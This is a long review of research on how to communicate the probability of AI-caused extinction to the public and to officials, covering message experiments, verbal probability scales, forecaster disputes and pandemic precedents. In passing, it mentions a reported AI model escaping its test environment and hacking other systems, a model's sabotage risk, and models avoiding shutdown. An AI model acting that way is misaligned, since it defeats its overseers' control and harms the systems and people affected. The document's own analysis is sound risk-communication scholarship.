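The p-values are adjusted because Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and with that many tests a few will look significant by chance.

The experiments gave little evidence that reading about extinction crowds out worry about present harms. Only one rating of present harms fell, in the second experiment, and the larger third experiment didn't reproduce the drop. In the third experiment, people also rated present harms as more likely than existential ones, whatever they had read.

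That is good evidence against distraction among individual readers. But as *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out, it doesn't show what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. A ministry with one small AI team has to choose which risks to work on, even though a survey respondent can worry about all of them at once.

The experiments provide less evidence about perceived probability. A rise of a quarter of a point is only about 6% of the length of a five-point scale, and it was in beliefs about what AI could do. The main text reports no equivalent effect on how likely people thought existential harm was within ten years. The capability question also mixed capability with likelihood by asking how likely AI was to "cause or be capable of causing" the harm. Hoes and Gilardi recognised the problem after their first experiment and added separate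 questions, but their clearest results come from the combined question.

### Fear, hope and a single victim

Johanna's *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk?* describes an experiment on the tone of messages about AI catastrophe, conducted for a master's dissertation at Oxford and funded by Lightspeed Grants. It randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to read a fearful article, a hopeful one, a mixture of the two, or nothing. All three articles explained that future AI could cause a catastrophe through misuse or by escaping human control. The hopeful one stressed promising efforts to prevent this.

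The fearful article raised perceived risk the most and the hopeful one the least. On a seven-point scale, 9% of the fearful article's readers called the existential risk "extremely high", compared with 2% of the control group. The share who called it "extremely low" was a third of the control group's. Readers found the fearful article less credible, which may have reduced its effect.

The fearful article had less of an advantage in raising support for policies. All three articles increased support for a federal agency that would regulate AI as the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines. Support was highest after the hopeful article, though the differences between the articles could easily be due to chance. People were more supportive if they thought regulation would work. The fearful article increased support for a six-month pause in AI development the most. The fearful and hopeful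 articles both slightly increased people's intention to read or talk about the subject.

Johanna advises caution about the results, having tested too many things without firm hypotheses. A commenter also objected that with only one article per emotion, some other difference between the articles might explain the results. One such difference is that the fearful article left out the efforts to reduce the risk. Its readers had less reason to think anyone was dealing with the problem, so a higher estimate could have been a sensible response to what they read rather than an effect of fear.

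Describing a single victim can also make a warning stronger. Ward and colleagues tested this in *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid*, using stories about biased facial recognition, deepfakes, harmful chatbots and AI-designed chemical weapons. Each story had one version about a single victim and another that gave statistics. The 1,794 participants, from the United States, Britain and Australia, each read one story and rated their concern before and after.

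Concern rose after every story, but it rose more after stories about one victim, by only 0.06 points on the rating scale (p = 0.016). The researchers attribute the difference to vividness, because people rated the single-victim stories as more vivid and the gap mostly disappeared once the analysis accounted for vividness. (One graph's caption reverses the vividness result.) That analysis can't establish the cause, since people who were already more worried may have found their story more vivid. In research on charitable giving, where the idea began, the largest experiments have found that presenting one victim has close to zero effect.

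Three of the four subjects were harms that AI already causes. The fourth, an invented story about one future victim of an AI-designed nerve agent, was the most relevant to catastrophe and also the most compelling. A similar story about extinction could follow one family through the last week, but it would make extinction easier to imagine without making it more likely. Ward and colleagues don't take a position on whether raising concern is good.

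### The weakest theme

Some campaigners think it is a mistake to talk to the public about extinction at all. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue this in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, written on behalf of the Seismic Foundation, the agency Blue State and the think tank Centre for Future Generations. They openly aim to mobilise people, hoping that public pressure will produce laws that reduce AI risk.

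An October 2025 survey asked 1,063 Americans about 18 messages, three on each of six themes. Each person answered 15 questions, each showing four randomly chosen messages and asking which was most compelling and which was least. This method, called maximum difference scaling, forces people to choose between messages, whereas on an ordinary rating scale they can give every message a high score.

Messages about jobs did best, followed closely by messages about children. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, and those about existential risk did worst. Existential risk was the worst or second-worst theme for most groups, though it ranked fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

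The survey measured preferences between messages, and a message can rank last and still have an effect. Suppose three messages would persuade 30, 25 and 20 out of 100 readers to sign a petition. The third would rank last even though it persuaded 20 people. If none of the three persuaded anyone, one would still rank first. Trippenbach and colleagues didn't compare people who had read a message with people who hadn't, so their scores don't show which of these cases applies.

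Three messages are also a small sample of what one could say about a theme. One unpopular sentence about an AI therapist lowered the score of the mental health theme, which would otherwise have been about average. The ranking splits AI catastrophe across themes, since AI-assisted attacks with weapons of mass destruction could also cause mass death, and that theme scored better than extinction.

### Company heads and a real incident

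In the summer of 2026, Engagious, a company that runs focus groups, tested a script in favour of AI safety rules on conservative and liberal men and women. Participants turned a dial as they listened to show how they felt about each line. Its *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) does not include scores, the number of participants or the client's name.

In the first round, on 28 and 29 July, the script used warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei as the reason to worry about catastrophe. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. Appeals to expert opinion were also the least effective argument in the AI Impacts poll.

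For the second round, on 13 and 20 August, Engagious replaced the three men with a plain account of a recent incident in which an AI model had escaped its test environment and hacked other systems. Most participants hadn't heard of it, and many were horrified. According to Engagious, catastrophic risk no longer sounded like scaremongering to them.

The result is plausible, because a company head has an obvious motive to make the product sound powerful, while an incident is harder to explain away. But Engagious didn't randomly assign people to the two scripts, and it made other changes between the rounds. It added an admission that the danger sounded like science fiction, which may have made sceptics more receptive, and replaced a weak argument that AI makes people dumber with one that AI is dehumanising. Because the groups were small and Engagious published no scores, nobody outside the company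 can tell how much of the improvement came from mentioning the incident.

Even if all of it did, the incident was evidence that an AI system can escape and deceive, but not of how likely such a system is to kill everyone.

Participants in the first round supported all six proposed policies, including mandatory incident reports and a "kill switch", whether or not they worried about catastrophe. This suggests that the public doesn't have to accept a high probability of disaster before supporting such policies.

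### Before and after a warning

Other studies compared people's answers before and after a warning but had no control group. In 2023 Alexia Georgiadis of the Existential Risk Observatory, an advocacy group, showed 500 Americans and Dutch people news articles or videos about extinction from AI. Their average estimate of the chance that AI causes extinction within a century rose from 13.5% to 20.3%, and rose more after videos than after articles. Georgiadis didn't test how long the change lasted. In a smaller pilot by Noah Wilson, 52% of people became moderately or much more concerned about catastrophic AI risk after reading a three-minute explainer.

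At the Harvard book talk in March 2026, the mean estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The median rose from about 50% to about 70%, which overstates the change because Kestin and Soares offered answers in bands and the median moved up by one band. Of the 89 people who answered both times, 54 chose the same band, 29 a higher one and 6 a lower one. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimate, and two lowered it.

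The results leave out half of the roughly 180 people who attended. The audience was self-selected, and 93% agreed before the talk that the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. They answered the same questions again minutes after hearing Soares speak. Kestin and Soares acknowledge that some may have felt pressure to give higher answers, though the poll was anonymous. A control group, perhaps at a talk on another subject, would have shown how much answers change on their own. The lack of one matters more because Soares both gave the talk and co-wrote the study.

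In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested whether describing AI in human terms changes how people see it, and found that it made little difference. They had funding from the American and South Korean governments and no stake in whether concern about AI rose. They also gave 97 of their 815 participants a "Doomsday" packet of published articles about catastrophic risks, mainly to check that one reading session could change anyone's views.

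Readers of the Doomsday packet came to view AI's effect on society more negatively. The Bayes factor was about 147,000, which means that the data fit a change that many times better than no change. This measures the strength of the evidence, not the size of the change. The readers also became less confident that testing can make AI safe (Bayes factor 37). The evidence was inconclusive on whether they changed their views about whether humans could lose control of AI, a question much closer to the packet's subject.

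Hou and colleagues asked the same question about society before and after the reading, but they asked different sets of questions about safety testing and loss of control, always in the same order. If the second set on safety testing happened to draw gloomier answers, confidence would seem to fall even if nobody had changed their mind. Comparing these readers with the people who read neutral packets and answered the same questions would have revealed this, but the Doomsday analysis used only its own readers.

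### Whether people shut out extinction

Trippenbach and colleagues give three reasons why people resist warnings of extinction. Reminders of death make people defensive, a claim from terror management theory in psychology. People also underestimate exponential growth, so rapid AI progress seems unrealistic. And they engage less with dangers unconnected to their own lives. Trippenbach and colleagues add that few people searched online for "AI extinction" even after prominent warnings, but searches about AI regulation rose after news of suicides linked to chatbots in August 2025.

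Kendall-Taylor (2026) makes a related objection in *Better AI Starts With Better Framing of AI*, arguing that apocalyptic language makes AI seem unstoppable and so leads people to give up on solutions. Kendall-Taylor runs the FrameWorks Institute, which studies how to talk about social issues. The institute's *Methods Supplement Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) describes research on messages about AI, including interviews, group discussions and survey experiments with 8,255 Americans. But that research concerned AI's effects on society in general, and Kendall-Taylor's article cites no experiment in which a warning of extinction reduced support for regulation.

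In the Oxford experiment, a frightening article increased support for both regulation and a pause. Concern also rose in the Zurich experiments and in the studies without control groups. If most people reacted defensively to any mention of extinction, at least one of these averages should have stayed the same or fallen. The Oxford results support a milder version of Kendall-Taylor's argument, because people who thought regulation would work were more likely to support it.

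However, these experiments are a poor test of whether people avoid the subject. Most participants were members of online panels who were paid to read the text, and Hou and colleagues excluded anyone who failed a comprehension test. In ordinary life, the same people could scroll past. The search data are more relevant to avoidance, though they stop in 2025. The huge audience for Coxon's resignation post the following September suggests that people don't always avoid the subject, though a view may be only a glance. A better test would offer readers a page of real headlines and record which ones they open.

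The trials are compatible with the ranking of themes. Hoes and Gilardi found that extinction headlines raised concern about extinction, though participants still thought present harms more likely. The claim that people shut out talk of extinction is therefore too strong, at least for people who have read the warning. The evidence better supports the claim that jobs and children strike more people as compelling reasons to act than extinction does. A campaigner can reasonably choose a theme on that basis, but an official who has to explain the risk of extinction can't, because a leaflet about jobs wouldn't tell anyone how likely extinction is.

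### The missing format trial

No published trial appears to have kept a message about AI catastrophe the same and varied only how it presents the probability. AI Impacts varied how people gave their answers, not how they received the estimate. In a national survey experiment, *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, by Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues, compared pictures of virtual assistants, personal robots and menacing film AIs with no picture. The pictures, none of which showed a probability, made no difference by themselves to support for developing, funding or banning AI, but they changed the effect of the accompanying text.

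Communicators have to borrow advice from other fields. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) recommends giving a number in more than one format. Its example, "five out of every 100 people", would have to be changed to count possible futures instead of people, because extinction would kill everyone.

The simplest trial would compare "0.5%", "1 in 200" and "extinction in 5 of 1,000 possible futures" in otherwise identical texts. A fuller one would add three more formats:

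- 0.5% together with the count of futures
- an icon array of 1,000 futures
- a logarithmic ladder with the probability printed at every mark

Testing each of the six formats at both 0.5% and 5% would take twelve groups. A thirteenth group could read the text with no number, to show whether giving a figure helps.

The researchers should check that participants understand the estimate and ask them how worried they are and which policies they support. They should also ask for participants' own estimates, randomly assigning the response format, and repeat the questions two weeks later. The most useful result would be how much more worried participants are when given an estimate of 5% than when given one of 0.5%, in each format.

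The number of people needed in each group to detect a difference between two groups is roughly:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 1.28)² ÷ d²

Here d is the effect size, 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% significance level, and 1.28 gives a 90% chance of detecting a real effect. The pooled 1-in-X effect was 0.42. Detecting an effect half that size would take about 480 people per group. Testing whether the gap between 0.5% and 5% is larger in one format than in another takes twice as many per group, because it compares two differences. Twelve groups of about 950 come to 11,400 people, and Hoes and Gilardi recruited nearly that many in under five months.

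## What officials are given: words, numbers and the dispute over AI estimates

Analysts usually give officials a phrase instead of a numerical probability, and the officials have to guess what the analysts meant. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018) describes a misunderstanding of this kind before the Bay of Pigs invasion in 1961. The US Joint Chiefs of Staff privately gave a force of Cuban exiles about a 30% chance of toppling Fidel Castro, but in their report they told President Kennedy that the plan had "a fair chance of success". Kennedy thought this meant the odds were good, while the general who wrote the phrase had expected people to read "fair" as "not too good".

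Governments and scientific bodies have since given such phrases fixed meanings. Their lists include a phrase for a 30% chance, but have almost none to distinguish between probabilities below 1%, where the superforecasters' estimate of extinction from AI lies.

### The bottom of the official scales

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate science for the United Nations, assigns a range of probabilities to each of its likelihood terms. American and British intelligence analysts use similar lists of terms. Britain's National Risk Register, the public version of the government's assessment of national emergencies, uses numbered likelihood levels.

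| Scale | Lowest band | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| IPCC | Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |
| US intelligence | Almost no chance, or remote | 1–5% |
| UK intelligence | Remote chance | Above 0% to about 5% |
| UK National Risk Register | Level 1 | Below 0.2% |

A British analyst who follows *Explaining uncertainty in UK intelligence assessment*, the government's guide to its scale, would call a 1% risk a "remote chance" and use the same words for 1 in a million. The IPCC's lowest term also covers both. Yet one risk is 10,000 times the other. The American scale, in ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), starts at 1%, so strictly it has no words for anything smaller. (ODNI is the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the American agencies.)

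The scales also differ on larger probabilities. A 40% chance is "unlikely" to an American analyst, a "realistic possibility" to a British one and "about as likely as not" to the IPCC. British terms can also conflict with each other. *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) calls the 5–25% likelihood of a new pandemic "High", while The Record, explaining how the register's percentages relate to the intelligence scale, calls the same range "highly unlikely".

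Analysts may not use the lists much. A writer in The Cipher Brief who had written and edited thousands of intelligence assessments said only a tiny percentage used the American framework.

### What readers take the words to mean

The psychologist David Budescu and colleagues have tested the IPCC's probability terms by giving people sentences from its reports and asking what probability they thought the writers had in mind. In their largest study, which covered 24 countries and 17 languages, people's answers were closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. They took "very unlikely" to mean something more probable than the IPCC's definition, and "very likely" something less probable. Printing the numerical range beside each term brought people's answers closer to the official definitions and helped them distinguish between the terms.

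For AI, adding the range would solve only part of the problem. A reader who sees "exceptionally unlikely (0–1%)" knows that the risk is not 10%, but still can't tell whether it is 0.5% or 1 in a million. The analyst would have to give the estimate itself, as in "exceptionally unlikely (about 0.5%)".

Another approach is to choose better words. Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2017), in *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*, measured what people understood by each probability phrase, then built scales from the results. People understood these scales better than the ones the IPCC and the American and British intelligence services were using. But scales based on everyday usage can help only where people already use different phrases for different probabilities, and hardly anyone has an everyday phrase for 1 in 10,000 that they would not also use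 for 1 in 100,000.

### What vagueness costs

Some intelligence officials defend vague words by arguing that world politics is too complicated for anything more precise. Friedman, Baker and colleagues tested this with 888,328 forecasts from tournaments that an American intelligence research agency sponsored between 2011 and 2015. The 1,832 forecasters gave percentages for 380 yes-or-no questions, such as whether North Korea would detonate a nuclear bomb by a certain date. The researchers divided the percentage scale into bands, rounded every forecast to the middle of its band, and checked how much this reduced accuracy.

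They measured accuracy with the Brier score, which is the squared gap between the forecast and what happened. If someone gives an event a 60% chance and it happens, the score is (1 − 0.6)², or 0.16. If it doesn't happen, the score is 0.6², or 0.36. Lower scores are better. The table shows how much worse the median score became after rounding:

| Forecasts rounded to | All forecasters | Superforecasters |
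|---|---|---|
| ODNI's seven bands | 0.9% | 1.7% |
| Seven equal bands | 1.2% | 10.2% |
| Three equal bands | 7.3% | 54.7% |
| Two equal bands | 22.1% | 141.7% |

Three bands correspond to low, moderate and high confidence, and two bands to phrases such as "we judge that", which convey only that something is probably true. Rounding reduced superforecasters' accuracy the most because their errors were already so small. If a superforecaster gives 2% to an event that doesn't happen, the squared error is 0.0004. Rounding the forecast to 7%, the middle of the lowest of seven equal bands, raises the error to about 0.005, nearly 13 times as much. ODNI's bands reduce accuracy less because they are narrower near 0% and 100%.

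This is good evidence against replacing a skilled forecaster's 20% with "unlikely", but much weaker evidence that anyone can tell a 0.1% risk from a 1% risk. Friedman and colleagues don't report how many questions concerned very rare events, but even 380 such questions would have been too few. The probability that none of the events happened would be 68% if each had a 1 in 1,000 chance, and 96% if each had a 1 in 10,000 chance. Seeing no events would therefore do little to show which of these two forecasts was right.

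The forecasters weren't very careful with small chances either. About 19% of all forecasts were exactly 0% or 100%. Among forecasts below about 14%, rounding slightly improved the median score for forecasters overall, though it still made superforecasters less accurate. The average superforecaster could reliably use about 11 equal bands, each about nine percentage points wide, so 0.1% and 1% would fall in the same band. The average forecast was made only 76 days before its question closed, so the tournaments didn't test whether anyone could forecast as far ahead as 2100.

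### How officials respond to numbers

Another argument for vague words is that a percentage makes a guess look scientific and so encourages rash decisions. Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser tested this in *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (2017) with 407 national security professionals, most of them American officers around the rank of colonel. They described proposed operations, giving the chances in words to some participants and in percentages to others. In one operation, special forces would try to rescue three aid workers from a compound in Syria. Some participants read that the hostages were "likely" to be there, and others read that the chance was 65%.

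Where the numbers had an effect, they made people more cautious. In a sample of 199 officials who considered only the rescue, average support for it on a seven-point scale was 5.3 with words and 4.5 with numbers. Support for waiting for more information was 3.1 with words and 4.1 with numbers. Among 1,458 members of the public who took the survey online, numbers reduced average support for the operations by 0.45 points. But in the main sample of 208 officials, the overall drop was only 0.10 points, which could easily be due to chance.

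In the rescue scenario, one group read that the mission was "unlikely" to wound or kill civilians, and the other read that there was a 35% chance it would. The word "unlikely" may have hidden some of the danger from the first group, since someone who took it to mean 10% would be keener on the mission. Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser leave open whether the second group's extra caution came from thinking harder about risk or from disliking decisions that rest on numbers.

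With AI, it isn't obvious which choice officials would regard as the risky one. A number might make a minister hesitate to let companies build more powerful systems, or to sign a treaty that stops them. It might also make the minister want to wait for better evidence, which could be a mistake if the danger arrives before the evidence does. The rescue briefing contained no probability near 0.5%, so we can't tell from it whether officials would take such a number seriously.

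Officials did worse when they had to produce numbers themselves. In a second experiment, participants judged the chances that 35 statements about world affairs were true. Officials who answered in percentages had Brier scores 14% worse than those who chose from seven phrases, mainly because their answers were too extreme. The difference was not significant among the better half of the assessors. Training may help. In *The World is More Uncertain Than You Think*, Friedman (2025) studied how 1,894 national security officials judge uncertainty and found that two minutes of training significantly improved their performance. For AI, it would be safer to brief a minister with estimates from practised forecasters than to ask the minister's staff for their own.

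### Ranges, confidence and trust

Officials may worry that admitting uncertainty will make the public trust them less. Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues tested this in five experiments with 5,780 people, including readers of the BBC News website. Participants read figures on subjects such as unemployment and migration, with or without a statement of uncertainty. A numerical range made people see the figure as less certain but reduced their trust in it, and in its source, only slightly if at all. A verbal warning that the true figure might be higher or lower reduced trust more.

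This is reassuring about ranges around a measurement, but the spread of AI estimates reflects a disagreement between people. A range for unemployment describes how far one survey might be off. If a note puts the risk of extinction from AI at "0.4% to 20%", no single method produced both ends, and the true figure could lie outside them. Readers might lose more trust on seeing a gap that wide than on seeing a survey's range, though they might also distrust a note that hid it. It would be clearer to name who gave each figure.

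American analysts also have to state how confident they are in the basis for a judgment, which is separate from how likely the event is. ODNI forbids them to put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, because readers confuse the two.

Analysts can cause the same confusion by giving only a probability or only a confidence level. Friedman, Baker and colleagues describe a 2017 American intelligence report on Russian interference in the 2016 presidential election. The report listed 14 probability terms, but its key judgments used confidence levels instead. The CIA and FBI had "high confidence" that Vladimir Putin had tried to help Donald Trump win, while the National Security Agency (NSA) had "moderate confidence". Readers couldn't tell whether the NSA thought the claim was less probable or had weaker evidence for it.

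An AI briefing could avoid this by putting the estimate and the department's confidence in separate sentences. One might give the superforecasters' estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100, about 0.4%. The other might state that the department has low confidence in any single estimate because nobody can check such forecasts against past cases.

### How AI reports word the risk

Reports on AI are often vaguer than intelligence assessments. According to Scribner, the 2026 International AI Safety Report, an assessment by a large international group of experts, concluded that today's systems can't cause humanity to lose control. That conclusion doesn't give officials a probability for the systems that companies will build next, which most AI estimates are about.

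Anthropic's February 2026 report on its model Claude Opus 4.6 assessed the risk of sabotage, meaning harmful actions the model takes on its own that could contribute to a later catastrophe. It described this risk as "very low but not negligible". Without a range attached, the phrase could mean 0.5% or 1 in a million. OpenAI's 2025 safety framework uses the labels "High" and "Critical" for how capable a model is in dangerous areas, but a hurried reader could mistake them for levels of risk.

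Anthropic's February report described the risk from one existing model as "very low", while Evan Hubinger's "more than 10%" in September was a personal estimate covering all AI over ten years. An official who read both might wrongly think that the company had changed its mind or was contradicting itself. Small risks from individual models can also add up. If a company released ten models and each independently carried a 0.1% risk of catastrophe, the total risk would be about 1%.

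In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) argue that current methods often rely on selective testing and undocumented assumptions. They propose adapting probabilistic risk assessment, the approach that Rasmussen's team used for nuclear reactors. This would force companies to write down the steps that could lead to a disaster, but it would not supply the missing failure rates, which even the reactor team had trouble estimating.

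The UK government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), published on 14 July, does not include AI catastrophe on its risk matrix. The government treats AI as a "chronic" risk, like climate change, and assesses it by a different method. Departments must still show how AI could worsen the emergencies on the matrix, for instance by making cyberattacks faster and easier to launch. The register also uses reasonable worst-case scenarios, which exclude highly unlikely extremes, so extinction would probably be missing even if AI were on the matrix.

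If it were included, its level would depend heavily on whose estimate the government used. The register mostly rates how likely an event is within five years. If the risk is spread evenly over time, a 0.5% risk by 2100 comes to about 0.03% in five years, which is level 1, the lowest. A 10% risk by 2100 comes to 0.7%, which is level 2. Hubinger's lower bound of 10% within a decade comes to just over 5%, which is level 4 of 5, the same as a new pandemic.

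### The argument for leaving the numbers out

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that estimates of extinction from AI are too unreliable to inform policy. They think an estimate should influence public decisions only if people who disagree could accept its basis. Insurers can use records of past accidents, and astronomers can use a well-tested theory of how asteroids move, but AI forecasters have neither. Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that forecasters can justify their estimates by their record on other questions, because skill at predicting elections or wars may not carry over to a one-off event with a tiny probability.

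The forecasting tournaments support that last doubt, because ordinary scoring barely penalises errors about rare events. Someone who says 1% when the true chance is 0.01% will usually receive a Brier penalty of 0.0001, too small to notice among the errors on other questions.

Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, quotes Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that forecasters have no special knowledge or evidence that makes "their hunches more credible than yours or ours or anyone else's". Shendruk calls p(doom) "a hunch with a percent sign" and argues that a famous researcher's reputation stands in for the missing data. Averaging many hunches doesn't help, on this view, because it only turns a lot of baseless numbers into one. (The article also misdates one of the numbers it criticises, moving Hubinger's ten-year estimate to 2030.)

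Scribner also quotes Geoffrey Hinton calling such estimates "a wild guess", but Hinton still gives one and evidently thinks a guess is better than silence. Even people who reject the numbers find it hard to avoid judging the probability. Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher who thinks the danger is overblown, also calls any estimate a wild guess, but says that AI doom is "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". This compares two probabilities, and an official could reasonably ask how much less likely LeCun means.

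### The argument for a shared set of estimates

In the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger, research director of the Forecasting Research Institute, says that people at congressional hearings on AI already assume the risk is large enough to matter, but rarely say how large they think it is. He says a published set of estimates would let them explain whether they were more or less worried than the forecasters who made it, and why. He compares such estimates to the regular surveys of economists' inflation expectations, which go back to the 1960s and show how opinions change.

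The comparison is imperfect because economists soon find out what inflation was. Karger doesn't claim that the AI figures are accurate, and admits that researchers "don't know how to elicit forecasts in low-probability domains". Karger thinks the estimates could be useful even if they are all wrong, because they show where people disagree.

A later project by the institute brought together 22 people in two groups, one of which put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 25% and the other at 0.1%. The participants spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours each on the subject and came to understand each other's arguments, but their estimates hardly converged. The researchers also looked for questions about the years to 2030 whose answers might narrow the gap. They expected even the best of these to narrow it by only about one percentage point.

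The groups' answers to further questions were closer than their headline figures. Both thought there was about a 90% chance that AI would outperform people at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100. The worried group gave a 40% chance of a very bad outcome from AI within the next 1,000 years, and the sceptics gave 30%. "Very bad" included extinction, or the death of at least half of humanity together with a large fall in wellbeing. Much of their disagreement was therefore about timing. An official who was given only the 25% and 0.1% figures would probably conclude that the sceptics saw nothing to worry about.

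Narayanan and Kapoor could take the same project as evidence for their side. If capable people study a question for up to 100 hours and still differ by a factor of 250, the evidence must have very little effect on their answers. That seems right about the numbers, but the project also gave officials a useful account of what each group expected to happen and what would change its mind. For example, the sceptics said their estimate would rise from 0.1% to 1% if an independent body found that AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. ODNI already tells analysts to identify indicators of this kind.

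Karger also concedes that a policymaker can't easily rely on a "black box number" from strangers on the internet. Karger finds it more natural for officials to use analysts who explain the mechanisms behind a forecast, so the two sides disagree less on this point than they seem to.

### How low the bar should be

Huw Price puts the acceptable risk at about 1 in 10 million, which is so low that precise estimates hardly matter. An official wouldn't have to decide whether the risk is 25% or 0.1%, because even 0.1% is 10,000 times the acceptable level.

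Price answers the Pascal's mugging objection by saying that the probabilities people give for AI catastrophe are far from tiny. That answer depends on estimates that Narayanan and Kapoor reject. They could add that the college graduates' median estimate fell from 2% to 1 in 30 million, below Price's threshold, when the survey switched to the 1-in-X format and added examples.

The dispute is therefore over whether advocates of action must first prove that the risk is above the threshold, or companies must first show that it is below. Narayanan and Kapoor have a strong case that no one can prove it is above. Showing that it is below would be equally hard, because companies would need extraordinary confidence in their own reasoning.

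### When the calculation itself may be wrong

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, explain why very small calculated risks are so hard to trust. A report that puts the risk of a disaster at one in a billion really gives the probability if its own argument is sound. To get the full probability, the reader has to allow for the chance that the argument has a flaw:

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

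Here X is the disaster and A means that the argument is sound. P(X | A) is the probability given in the report, one in a billion, and P(X | not A) is the probability of disaster if the argument is flawed. Ord and colleagues suppose a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument is flawed, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster if it is. Multiplying these gives one in a million, so the total probability of disaster is about a thousand times the report's figure.

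A 1 in 1,000 chance of error is a generous assumption for a complicated argument. Ord and colleagues estimate from retraction rates that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers would have to be withdrawn if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. The share of flawed papers is higher, because many don't need to be retracted. Hospital staff give the wrong dose of a drug about 1–2% of the time, even though the arithmetic is simple and lives depend on it.

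Safety arguments for AI are likely to be weaker. Barrett and colleagues examined a small part of an argument that an AI system does not pose an unacceptable risk of cyberattacks. That part had seven components, all of which had to hold. To be 95% confident that all seven hold, one would need to be 99.3% confident in each, since 0.993⁷ is about 0.95. With 95% confidence in each, confidence in all seven would be about 70%.

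Suppose a company calculates that its new model has a 1 in a million chance of causing a catastrophe. An official has 95% confidence in the argument and thinks that, if it is flawed, the chance of catastrophe is 1 in 1,000. (All three figures are for illustration.) The total is:

0.000001 × 0.95 + 0.001 × 0.05 ≈ 0.000051

The total is about 1 in 20,000, roughly 50 times the company's figure, and 98% of it comes from the possibility that the argument is wrong. If the company reworked its calculation and got 1 in 10 million, the total would hardly change. If it halved the chance of a flaw, perhaps by letting outsiders attack the argument, the total would fall by nearly half. A second, independent argument for safety would help even more, because both arguments would have to fail.

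One objection is that doubt about an argument could just as well mean that the risk is lower. Ord and colleagues reply that when the calculated risk is close to zero, almost any alternative is higher. They accept that when the estimate is very high, almost any alternative is lower. Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety researcher, has put the chance of doom at 99.99%. Someone who allowed a 10% chance that his reasoning is wrong, and put the risk at 10% in that case, would arrive at about 91%. Estimates in the middle are much less sensitive to doubt. Allowing for a small chance of error might move a calculated risk of 10% only to 10.001%.

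The weak point of the formula is P(X | not A), which the reader has to guess. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly call 1 in 1,000 another hunch. A high enough guess could also make any far-fetched danger look serious, which is the problem of Pascal's mugging again. A flawed proof that a new toaster is harmless, for example, shouldn't make anyone fear human extinction. The formula is alarming only where there is a separate reason to think the danger would be real if the safety argument failed. People disagree about how strong that reason is for AI, but even the sceptical group in Karger's project didn't treat the danger as negligible.

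### Writing the briefing note

Someone who accepts Narayanan and Kapoor's argument would leave extinction probabilities out of a briefing note. The note would describe how AI might cause a disaster, the evidence for each step, and which policies make sense whether the risk is high or low. Requiring companies to report serious incidents might be one such policy, since it would help even if extinction were impossible. A ban on advanced AI would be harder to defend without some view of the probability.

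Karger's argument supports including several estimates in the note, with the group, date, outcome and period for each, and explaining where the groups disagree. The note should also list events that would change the groups' minds. It shouldn't average the estimates, because a single figure would hide the disagreement the official needs to know about.

Following Price, the writer would ask how high the risk must be for a particular policy to be worthwhile, then whether anyone can confidently say the risk is lower than that. This works best for measures with few drawbacks. If a policy would delay medical advances or increase the risk of war, the writer would have to set out those dangers too, because otherwise the low threshold would justify almost any policy.

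Officials can use Ord and colleagues' argument to test reassuring claims. If a company says that a risk is "very low", the official should ask what the number is, how likely the argument behind it is to be wrong, and what would happen if it were. If the company says one in a million but can't answer the other two questions, the official shouldn't present that figure in a note as the whole risk.

Most of this advice fits into one note, even though its advocates disagree. A short passage on extinction could read:

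Forecasters disagree widely about how likely AI is to cause human extinction by 2100. In a 2022 tournament, the median estimate was about 0.4% among superforecasters and 3% among AI specialists. These figures are personal judgments, and no one can check them against past cases. We have low confidence in any single figure, including figures much lower than these.

Narayanan and Kapoor would presumably still cut the second sentence. But a minister who has read "more than 10%" in a newspaper will probably ask about the numbers anyway, and an adviser who has left them out will have to answer from memory.

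## The record from pandemics

Health ministers have several times had to act on disputed odds of a disaster, and inquiries later recorded what their advisers believed, what the public was told and what happened. These histories can't show what different wording would have achieved, but they involve real decisions, unlike most experiments on ways of presenting probabilities.

### 1976: odds that nobody said aloud

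In early 1976 a swine flu virus infected recruits at Fort Dix, an army camp in New Jersey. It resembled the virus that scientists blamed for the 1918 pandemic, which had killed about 500,000 Americans. By March investigators had found one death, 13 sick men and signs that up to 500 recruits had caught the virus. They had found no spread between people anywhere else in the world.

On 10 March a committee of outside experts met at the government's Center for Disease Control (CDC). Neustadt and Fineberg (1978), in *The Swine Flu Affair*, a history commissioned by a later health secretary, report that most members privately put the chance of a pandemic somewhere between 2% and 20%. None of them argued for a figure at the meeting. The estimate then grew as it travelled upwards:

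| Date | Source | Chance of an epidemic |
|---|---|---|
| 10 March | Most committee members, in private | 2% to 20% |
| 13 March | Memo by David Sencer, director of the CDC | "Strong possibility" |
| 15 March | James Dickson, a health official, answering the health secretary | "Unknown" |
| 15 March | Note from the health secretary, David Mathews, to the budget director | It "will kill one million Americans" |

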